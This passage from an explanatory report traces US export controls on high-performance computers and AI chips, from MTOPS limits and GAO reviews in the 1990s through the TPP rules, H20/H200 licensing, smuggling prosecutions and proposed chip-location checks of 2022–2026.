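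The department provided little documentation for its argument, but it was right about where things were heading. GAO had counted the finished machines that a foreign manufacturer might sell, but had not yet given much weight to what a buyer could assemble from small machines.

### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

Under the 1994 rule, exporters were not to add up the scores of computers joined by local networks. This was reasonable, since a seller cannot know what a customer will connect later, but it left a large gap. An institute in a tier 3 country could buy twenty desktop computers of 3,500 MTOPS each without a license, because each is far below the limit. Together they would have a nominal 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of August 2000. If the institute ordered them openly from a dealer, the answer to all four questions about adversarial access would be no.

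Clusters built from readily available parts had roughly that performance. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that they had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed this in February 2000. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India, a tier 3 country.

A few years earlier, a lack of software had made it hard to build supercomputers from common processors. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a paper by American and Russian specialists, already considered these processors almost impossible to control, because manufacturers produced them by the hundred thousand and tens or hundreds would fit in a suitcase. But the paper warned against assuming that anyone with enough chips could build a supercomputer. Without software to divide up the work and move the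 data, the hardware was "all but useless", and Intel had spent hundreds of person-years writing such software for its own parallel machines. By 2000, according to Livermore's analysis, the necessary system software was widely available. Users could download the Linux operating system for free, and universities around the world taught the necessary programming.

Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. But Livermore thought clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading parallel computers, and officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a vendor's tools, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Livermore suspected this extra work would trouble China and India less, because they had plenty of skilled labor at low wages.

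Some tasks suit clusters much better than others. A search through code keys splits almost perfectly, since each computer can check its own range of keys independently. In a simulation, neighboring cells affect one another, so the machines have to keep exchanging results. Calculations that can't be divided, or that must produce an answer within moments on a battlefield, might still need a traditional supercomputer. Industry experts put the market for these at about 300 a year. Controls on these machines could still pass the Stanford test, because they were few, specialized and hard to replace.

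GAO asked the experts whether officials could control the links instead. They answered that such a control would be extremely difficult to establish, because firms in many countries made the switches and interface cards, which were already cheap and widely available.

### The verdict of December 2000

GAO spent most of 2000 on a second review, interviewing officials from four departments and the CIA, staff at the three main weapons laboratories, and the large manufacturers. In December it called the export control system ineffective because controls on individual machines could not stop countries of concern from clustering uncontrolled machines to reach higher speeds.

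It also rejected the unit, MTOPS, which depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory and how well the parts of a computer communicated. As early as 1997, experts from government, industry and academia had found at a meeting that actual performance could differ from the score by a factor of two.

The President's explanations to Congress were also incomplete. The law required him to address every military use of the computers that a new limit would release from control. The 1998 Stanford study had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The report justifying the August increase mentioned 22 and did not explain how any of them would affect national security.

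GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene a panel of experts on alternatives, and that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures the United States needed. The Commerce Department broadly accepted the findings about clusters and MTOPS but rejected the recommendations. It said that existing government groups were already studying the problem, and that the best countermeasure was to make sure American forces kept access to the best computers. GAO asked for documents showing that such a study existed and received none.

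GAO's main evidence, the 70,000 MTOPS figure, is weak because it uses the unit that GAO called invalid, and GAO warned in an appendix that multiplying one machine's score by the number of machines is inaccurate. GAO also did not establish how many clusters in tier 3 countries were used for weapons work. But its argument holds even if the figure is far too high, because a cluster rated at half of 70,000 MTOPS would still have exceeded the limit of 28,000.

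Supporters of strict controls made a different argument, that delay has value. Their best example was India. Cray, the American supercomputer maker, applied in 1990 to sell a machine there, and the deal collapsed in 1993 after India had developed its own. Business groups called the case a horror story, but nonproliferation advocates told Johnston and others that the wait had set back a covert nuclear weapons program. That is plausible, but they didn't measure the setback, and by 2000 an Indian institute could have had a cluster in far less than three years.

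### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar members replaced MTOPS with a measure that the United States and Japan had proposed, adjusted peak performance (APP). The Commerce Department adopted it in April 2006. The formula is much simpler:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

Here *R* is the peak rate at which a processor performs floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second. The weight *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor, the type used in traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS. A desktop processor of the time that ran at 3 billion cycles per second and completed two such operations per cycle scored 0.3 × 0.006, or 0.0018. A manufacturer could put about 400 of them into one machine before reaching the limit of 0.75.

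The weights concentrated the control on specialized machines, where, by the Stanford test, it was most likely to work. The new rule still did not cover clusters, because it again excluded computers joined by local networks. By then few exporters needed a license. The Commerce Department had approved 247 licenses for high-performance computers in fiscal year 2000, worth $259.6 million. In fiscal year 2005 it approved 13, worth about $4.4 million, while all American computer exports totaled about $46.5 billion.

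The PlayStation 2 scored zero on the new scale, APP, because its fast units worked only with 32-bit numbers. APP also doesn't count the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so it leaves out most of what an AI chip does. The later American rules for these chips use TPP instead.

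## How the United States has classed AI chips since 2022

In late August 2022, the US government told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licenses to sell their fastest AI chips to China. A general rule followed on 7 October, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's client note *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The rule's limit applied to individual chips, and its main target was China.

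### Why AI became the reason

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), still devotes much of its explanation to weapons. BIS wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers "to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". It also cited radar, jamming, surveillance of citizens, and calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. GAO's auditors had heard about several of these uses in 1998. The new element was AI, as a way to process and analyze data for almost all the uses BIS listed.

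The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) was more specific when it revised the rule a year later. Its main worry was now that the chips could train frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, which might help to control unmanned combat systems, recognize targets or carry out cyberattacks. On this reasoning, a chip that stays in a data center can contribute to a weapon by training a model that the military uses.

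A large training run takes thousands of chips, so BIS also restricted exports for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a room 64 feet by 65 with a ten-foot ceiling. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit figure. The 1994 rule had ignored computers joined by local networks, but this definition counts their combined speed. The definition is hard to apply. One company pointed out to BIS, for example, that a Chinese operator could buy a smaller system and quietly expand it later.

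The tier system of 1996 had set separate limits for civilian and military buyers in China, so sellers had to tell the two apart. BIS now argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, made this much harder. It therefore required a license for every buyer in China, with a presumption of denial. AI gives another reason to doubt a buyer's promises, because a trained model is a file that a civilian company can copy and give to the army without moving any hardware. Inspectors can't tell who has the model by checking that the chips are where they should be.

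Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips, so a rule limited to goods leaving the United States would not have covered them. BIS used a *foreign direct product rule*, which extends American licensing requirements to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai can therefore need an American license even if it never enters the United States.

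### Processing speed and link speed

Under the 2022 test, a chip needed a license for China if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.
- Its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, came to 4,800 or more.

The link condition reflects how large training runs work. Each chip handles part of the job, and the chips must combine their results at every step before any of them can continue. Slow links leave the chips idle, so even a very fast chip can lose much of its value in a group of thousands.

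Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had evidently set both thresholds just low enough to cover the chip.

Nvidia then designed the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing speed as the A100 but links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 the company made the same change to the H100, whose links run at 900 gigabytes per second, and sold the result as the H800. The H800 had more than three times the rule's threshold for processing but needed no license, because the rule covered only chips that met both the processing and link-speed conditions. For most of a year, a Chinese company could openly order thousands of H800s, so its access was not adversarial by the four questions set out earlier.

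The slower links put these buyers at some disadvantage, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. BIS concluded in 2023 that some chips not covered by its controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It did not name the chips in that passage, but the description fits the A800 and H800.

### Total processing performance and performance density

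The revised test took effect on 17 November 2023 and has no link condition. (In one reply to a commenter, BIS said it had kept that condition, but the control text published with the reply doesn't contain it.) The first of its two measures is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C), and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a 2 because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its highest score counts. Many AI chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so they get the same score at both lengths.

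For the A100, the calculation gives 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as before. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that rate depends on a shortcut for data in which half the numbers are zero. BIS doesn't count the shortcut, so it uses a rate of 989.5, and the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. BIS added it because buyers could otherwise match the computing power of a few restricted chips with a larger number of small unrestricted ones. The area includes only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with an older process. The A100 measures 826 square millimeters, for a density of about 6.0, and the H100 measures 814, for a density of about 19.4.

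The two measures produce two classes of chip:

| Class | Sufficient on either line |
|---|---|
| Stricter (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more |
| | TPP of 1,600 or more, with density of 5.92 or more |
| Less strict (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800, with density from 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| | TPP of 1,600 or more, with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

License applications to export data-center chips in the stricter class to China faced a presumption of denial. For the less strict class, BIS created an exception that let exporters ship without a license if they notified it first, so that officials could judge the risk of each sale. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers were outside the control if their TPP was below 4,800 and eligible for the same exception if it was above that level.

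The last of these provisions covered a desktop graphics card for gaming, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,285. The 2022 test had not covered the card because its links were too slow. Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers a reduced version, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

By Sony's rating, the PlayStation 2 scores about 0.2 (0.0062 × 32) on the same scale. NCSA's cluster of 70 consoles scores about 14. It would take about 24,000 consoles to reach the limit of 4,800 and about 80,000 to match one H100.

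The next table applies both tests, using speeds and sizes that the manufacturers publish. Link and memory speeds are in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | Link speed | Memory speed | TPP | Density | License for China, 2022 test | License for China, 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | far below 600 | 3 | 0.2 | does not apply | no | no |
| RTX 4090 | 64 | 1,008 | 5,285 | 8.7 | no | yes, unless the exception applies |
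| A100 | 600 | 2,039 | 4,992 | 6.0 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 400 | 2,039 | 4,992 | 6.0 | no | yes |
| H100 | 900 | 3,350 | 15,832 | 19.4 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 400 | 3,350 | 15,832 | 19.4 | no | yes |
| H20 | 900 | 4,000 | 2,368 | 2.9 | no | no |
| H200 | 900 | 4,800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | yes | yes |

In 2023, BIS also extended its license requirements to more countries, because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and third countries. The requirements now covered many countries that the United States associated with security or missile-technology concerns or had placed under an arms embargo, except close allies. BIS would presumptively approve applications for most of the added countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. A separate provision applied this headquarters test to buyers elsewhere in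 the world.

### The H20 and the memory problem

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400.

Nvidia chose this number because of the thresholds. Chipmaking machines can print at most about 858 square millimeters in one exposure. A chip of that size with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 2.8, well above the 1.6 at which the less strict class begins. To avoid the controls, a manufacturer that uses one piece of silicon must therefore stay below 2,400, and it also needs a large piece to keep the density under 3.2. BIS intended unrestricted chips to need more silicon for the same processing speed, and the H20 has the same area as the H100 but only 15 percent of its speed.

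But TPP measures arithmetic, and memory often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read roughly all of the model's weights from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, it must read 70 gigabytes per token. At most, then, an H100 can manage

3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second,

and an H20 can manage

4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57.

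On this task the H20 is faster than a chip with almost seven times its score. The advantage shrinks or reverses when a data center serves many users at once, because a chip can then read each weight once and use it for several users, and arithmetic becomes the limit again. The H20 remained far inferior for training, but a control meant to keep China behind in AI had still allowed the sale of a good chip for inference.

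Both chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published that December, restricted this memory. BIS explained that advanced AI models need its capacity and speed. The limit was two gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of the stack, which every product then on the market exceeded.

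This measure mainly hindered China's development of its own AI chips. A Chinese company might design a good processor and still lack the memory for it, because two South Korean companies and one American company made nearly all of the world's supply. BIS described the broader aim as countering China's plan for an "independent and controllable" chip industry. The control didn't cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

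### The country tiers of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the license requirement for the strictest class of chips to the whole world. The AI Diffusion Rule, as people generally called it, divided countries into three groups:

- Eighteen allies and partners could buy almost freely.
- Countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained largely cut off.
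- Most other countries received a ceiling of 790 million TPP each for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

A buyer in the middle group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without drawing on its country's allowance. Companies with special authorization could build larger data centers if they met security conditions.

Earlier rules had classed single chips and left exporters to consider the total. This rule limited the total directly, which follows from the view that the danger lies in large numbers of chips. It also capped the computing power of India, Switzerland and Poland because of worries about China.

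The ceilings never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The administration considered the rule too burdensome for American companies and insulting to the countries in the middle group.

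The concern about training remained. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, another law firm's summary, describes BIS warnings about using American chips for Chinese models. Foreign companies that trained models for a Chinese party might end up on the Entity List, the government's list of restricted buyers, if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This could happen even if nobody had broken an export rule.

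### From the H20 to the H200

The H20's legal status changed twice in 2025. In April, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip to China. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory speed or link speed, so the controls now covered the two features that TPP leaves out. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion loss on stock and orders it could no longer use.

In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licenses after all. In August, President Trump confirmed that the government would receive 15 percent of the revenue. These decisions are hard to explain by the H20's performance, which did not change. In December, Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, with 25 percent going to the government. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's.

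The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into law on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau expected about 100 more license applications a year as a result.

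The limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limits, since a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

Three of the conditions concern how many chips go to China, whether they match their description, and who uses them.

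The total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed 50 percent of the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from its launch to the date of the application. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive half a million, with a combined TPP of 7.9 billion, or ten times the ceiling that the abandoned 2025 rule had set for a country such as India. The cap also discourages designing chips only for China, because a chip with no American sales has a limit of zero. The exporter must also show that its Chinese orders won't delay American ones or take factory capacity away from them.

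Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' memory capacity and their processing, memory and link speeds. It may test a sample from each shipment. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. Testing guards against inaccurate descriptions by the manufacturer, but it can't establish where a chip will be a year later.

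**Users.** The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military or weapons use and explain how the customer will screen and secure access to the chips. The exporter must also list any customers in China and certain other countries who will use the chips remotely. These conditions apply to a licensed shipment, while the November 2026 rule deals with renting in general.

The easier policy applies only to chips exported from the United States. Exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so an H200 made in Taiwan must be sent to the United States for testing before it can go to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised its tariff on imported chips at the same time, using the same performance thresholds. Routing the chips through the United States was therefore probably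 also meant to raise revenue, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but the government can collect a tariff when the chips arrive for testing.

### Chinese companies outside China

When BIS decided not to enforce the 2025 tiers, exporters could reasonably wonder whether they still needed a license to sell the most powerful chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. That requirement dated from November 2023, but the January 2025 rule had moved it, for those chips, into the new worldwide license requirement, which BIS was no longer enforcing. Malaysia, for example, had not been on the 2023 list of countries, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary there had needed a license only because of the parent's headquarters.

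The Bureau of Industry and Security answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), posted on Sunday 31 May. It said the 2023 requirement had continued to apply, because the policy of non-enforcement covered only what the later rule had added. It also allowed genuine data center operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice. This allowance makes more sense if officials knew that some operators had received chips without a license.

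The guidance affected Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips and AMD's MI350X. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many had reached such subsidiaries in the preceding year, but Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relayed a claim that Chinese companies had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way. It suggested that these purchases might explain a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but American and Malaysian companies were also building data centers there, so the rise alone doesn't show who bought the chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official and a prominent critic of the gap, blamed it on BIS's decision to stop enforcing parts of its own rules. His explanation is better supported than the estimates, since BIS itself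 acknowledged that exporters had been asking whether the requirement was still in force.

### Whether to sell

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the controls failed because they took away the company's Chinese customers and gave them a reason to buy from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended the H20 sales on similar grounds in July 2025, arguing that America should sell China enough chips to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The dependence would come largely from software, because programmers who have written their code for Nvidia's tools would find it slow and expensive to switch to another company's chips.

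Some companies that commented on the 2022 rule had made similar arguments. They told BIS that Chinese revenue paid for research in the United States and that controls would encourage foreign manufacturers to redesign their products without American parts. One added that China's military systems mainly use older, domestically made chips. BIS accepted that this was true of some weapons but said that advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design other weapons. It also acknowledged that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gap and promised to watch them.

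Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the main case for denial in September 2022. American policy had long been to stay a couple of generations ahead, and he thought the country now needed as large a lead as possible. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for strict controls because he expects training the most capable models to require millions of chips, which China could not obtain without imports. The January 2026 policy is closer to the one Sullivan rejected. It makes an older generation of chips available and withholds the newest, much as officials in the 1990s gave up controls on slower computers and kept them on faster ones.

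The revenue argument depends on whether Nvidia could sell the same chips elsewhere. If factories are at full capacity, another customer will buy any chip withheld from China, and Nvidia loses little. If there is spare capacity, it does lose revenue. BIS evidently considered a shortage possible, since it made exporters show that Chinese orders would not displace American ones, a requirement that protects American buyers only when capacity is short.

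Dependence is harder to judge because it requires Chinese companies to buy fewer domestic chips than they otherwise would. That could happen if Huawei had plenty to sell. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make and lacks the memory to make more, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. China's government also wanted a self-sufficient chip industry for decades before these controls, as BIS observed in 2024, so it is unlikely to abandon that goal because American chips are on sale again. American chips could still slow the shift to domestic ones by keeping programmers on Nvidia's software, but nobody who makes this argument has shown how large that effect would be or that it would outweigh the extra computing power.

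## Smuggling, and how officials check where chips are

A Chinese company that cannot get a license may still get restricted chips from someone who can buy them lawfully. If the chips left the United States legally, this is diversion, the movement of an exported item to a buyer, place or use that the government did not authorize. Chips can also be exported on false papers. In the preamble to a January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) called its controls effective but acknowledged that they had not entirely stopped diversion to China.

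### From the chip designer to the data center

Some data center operators buy AI chips directly from Nvidia. Others buy finished servers, which commonly hold eight chips each, from builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. Many buy through distributors, which makes the supply chain hard to follow. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that the few big distributors rarely sell to the final customer. They sell to resellers, which are small firms scattered around the world.

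Nvidia or a server builder is not liable for what happens after a reseller sells the chips on, unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that diversion is highly probable. A seller that sees a warning sign, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, must inquire, and it may not avoid finding out by telling its sales staff to stop customers from discussing the subject. But a company two or three sales away from the data center will see few warning signs, so it is less likely to be liable.

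The resellers are liable too, even abroad, because American law still applies to the goods. BIS can fine a foreign firm on its own authority. The Justice Department needs an indictment, and often an extradition, to put someone on trial. To trace the chips, it may also need company records that only a foreign government can obtain.

A domestic sale can be the weakest point in export controls. The Wire China found in court documents that a Houston company, Hao Global, had agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million. Hao Global's owner later pleaded guilty to smuggling. Lenovo called the deal a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork, and nothing in the documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Sales inside the United States didn't require an export license, so officials had no reason to review the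 deal.

The rule that BIS posted in November 2026 is mainly about renting chips, but it also requires sellers to find out more about foreign data centers. According to the National Law Review (2026), a seller must now obtain information about the data center's own know-your-customer checks, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of its customers. If the data center won't provide this, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States.

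Diversion can begin at the factory, when a chip designer understates a controlled chip's performance to get a foreign manufacturer to produce it. In 2023, BIS told manufacturers to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits, and that another company could package a chip that raised no suspicion into a more powerful product. Since January 2025, manufacturers have therefore needed a license for certain advanced chips unless the designer or the packaging company has BIS's approval or meets other conditions.

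### The criminal cases of 2025 and 2026

In the largest case, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment in March 2026 against Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as the final user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors to count, and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection.

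Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Chang has not appeared in court. The accusations against both men remain untested. Super Micro is not a defendant. In August it announced that an independent review had found that its current senior managers were unaware of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

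The Houston sale was part of a case that officials named Operation Gatekeeper. Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million of the scheme's funding came from China, and officials seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Prosecutors also charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who allegedly conspired to disguise shipments for Chinese buyers.

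Some attempts fail. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, 600 of which contained a controlled chip. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes how the sale failed. The order named a Thai company as the buyer, but the server seller noticed that the emails copied in a businessman who ran a company in China and included nobody from the Thai company. The chip manufacturer then tried to confirm the Thai user but couldn't. An order for 500 more servers, in the name of a second Thai company, also failed. The defendants are presumed innocent.

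Prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

The most politically damaging allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States for suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed has said that it obeys export control law and will cooperate. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. The board reinstated him 11 days later. Neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia is charged in any of the criminal cases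 above.

### How many chips

Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators found, and prosecutors usually give the value of the chips rather than the number, which can be roughly estimated from prices. Hao Global paid an average of about $23,000 per chip, and newer chips in complete servers cost more. At $25,000 to $50,000 per chip, the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025 would contain about 10,000 to 20,000 chips. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example needed 5,000 H100s for a little over five weeks, so one delivery of that size would be enough to train it.

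In the best-known overall estimate, published in 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of AI chips that reached China illegally in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with 140,000 as the middle value. The range is wide because they relied heavily on press reports of individual deals and had to guess how many deals went unreported. The Financial Times used a narrower method in July 2025. It drew on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade, and concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

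If the Super Micro allegations are true, 10,000 chips is too low for 2025, because a single network would have moved that many in weeks. The upper end is much harder to test. On this evidence, officials don't know even roughly how many chips get past the controls.

### Checks on buyers and chips

Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that the government could introduce within about a year. The table shows how they rated the main ones. A rating of "High" means that a state-backed buyer, a company using front firms and a professional broker would all find the check hard to evade.

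| Check | What it needs | What it can show | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records for a random sample of chips | Whether an American company sold directly to a forbidden buyer | Low |
| Site inspection | Access to the building and a list of the chips that should be there | Which chips are there that day | High |
| Video inspection | A secure live feed and staff who follow instructions | The same, less reliably | Medium |
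| Return requests | A registry of chips, and storage and trained staff at embassies | Whether randomly chosen chips are still in the country | High |
| Signal-delay measurement | New software on the chips and trusted servers nearby | How far away a working chip can be | High |
| Customer checks | Ownership records and lists of restricted buyers | Whether a buyer has hidden ties to a restricted company | Medium |

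These ratings are the judgment of two researchers, who did not test the checks. The rating for site inspections looks generous after the Super Micro case, in which the defendants allegedly prepared replicas with convincing labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works, look for tampered labels and confirm the identity of the people who meet them at the site. Smugglers can forge serial numbers, so the best way to verify a chip is to switch it on and have it identify itself with the secret cryptographic key stored inside it. Inspectors also need to know what should be in the building. BIS's records show how many chips an exporter has shipped to a customer over time, but most data centers are not required to keep a current inventory for BIS.

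Inspecting a site by video costs less than visiting it. Fixed cameras can film continuously, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. The main danger is synthetic video, so the auditor makes unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

With return requests, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Because the choice is random, even a small sample would probably reveal large-scale diversion. If an owner has diverted a tenth of its chips and BIS asks for 30, the chance that the owner still has all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. The requests would disrupt data centers little, since they already replace broken chips. The supercomputing center NCSA replaced about 0.45 percent of its A100s and H100s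 each year. But the registry doesn't exist yet, and in many countries it would depend on foreign governments and resellers to report each sale.

Exporters check customers before the sale, when an order is easiest to refuse. They already collect names, addresses and financial statements. For risky orders, Avellar and Grunewald want them to also trace the owners and check everyone involved against the government's lists, usually with commercial software that searches company records. A front company with clean records can still pass, and the checks don't help once the chips have shipped. Avellar and Grunewald also propose independent audits of the exporters' checks, which they rate medium, and several checks on what customers do with their computing power, which fall under compute governance.

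### Measuring distance by delay

A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so the time until the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ c × t ÷ 2,

where *d* is the distance, *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and *t* is the delay. The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back.

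Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip that should be in a Malaysian data center across the strait, and the reply takes 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most

300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometers away.

Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. It is probably much less than 600 kilometers away, because light in optical fiber travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables don't run straight, and the chip takes time to sign the reply.

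A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometers away, a range that includes most of China, but it may be in Malaysia behind a congested network. Owners can always add delay, so officials would have to treat a persistently slow or silent chip as a reason to investigate.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler might also use unusually fast connections to make a chip seem closer than it is. That could defeat a check that assumes ordinary internet speeds, but not one that uses the speed of light in a vacuum as its limit. An attacker who controlled the trusted server could still report false times, and one who extracted the chip's key could answer in its place. The method also can't find a chip in a crate or a warehouse, which is where a chip is likely to be when it is diverted.

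Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

### BIS's resources

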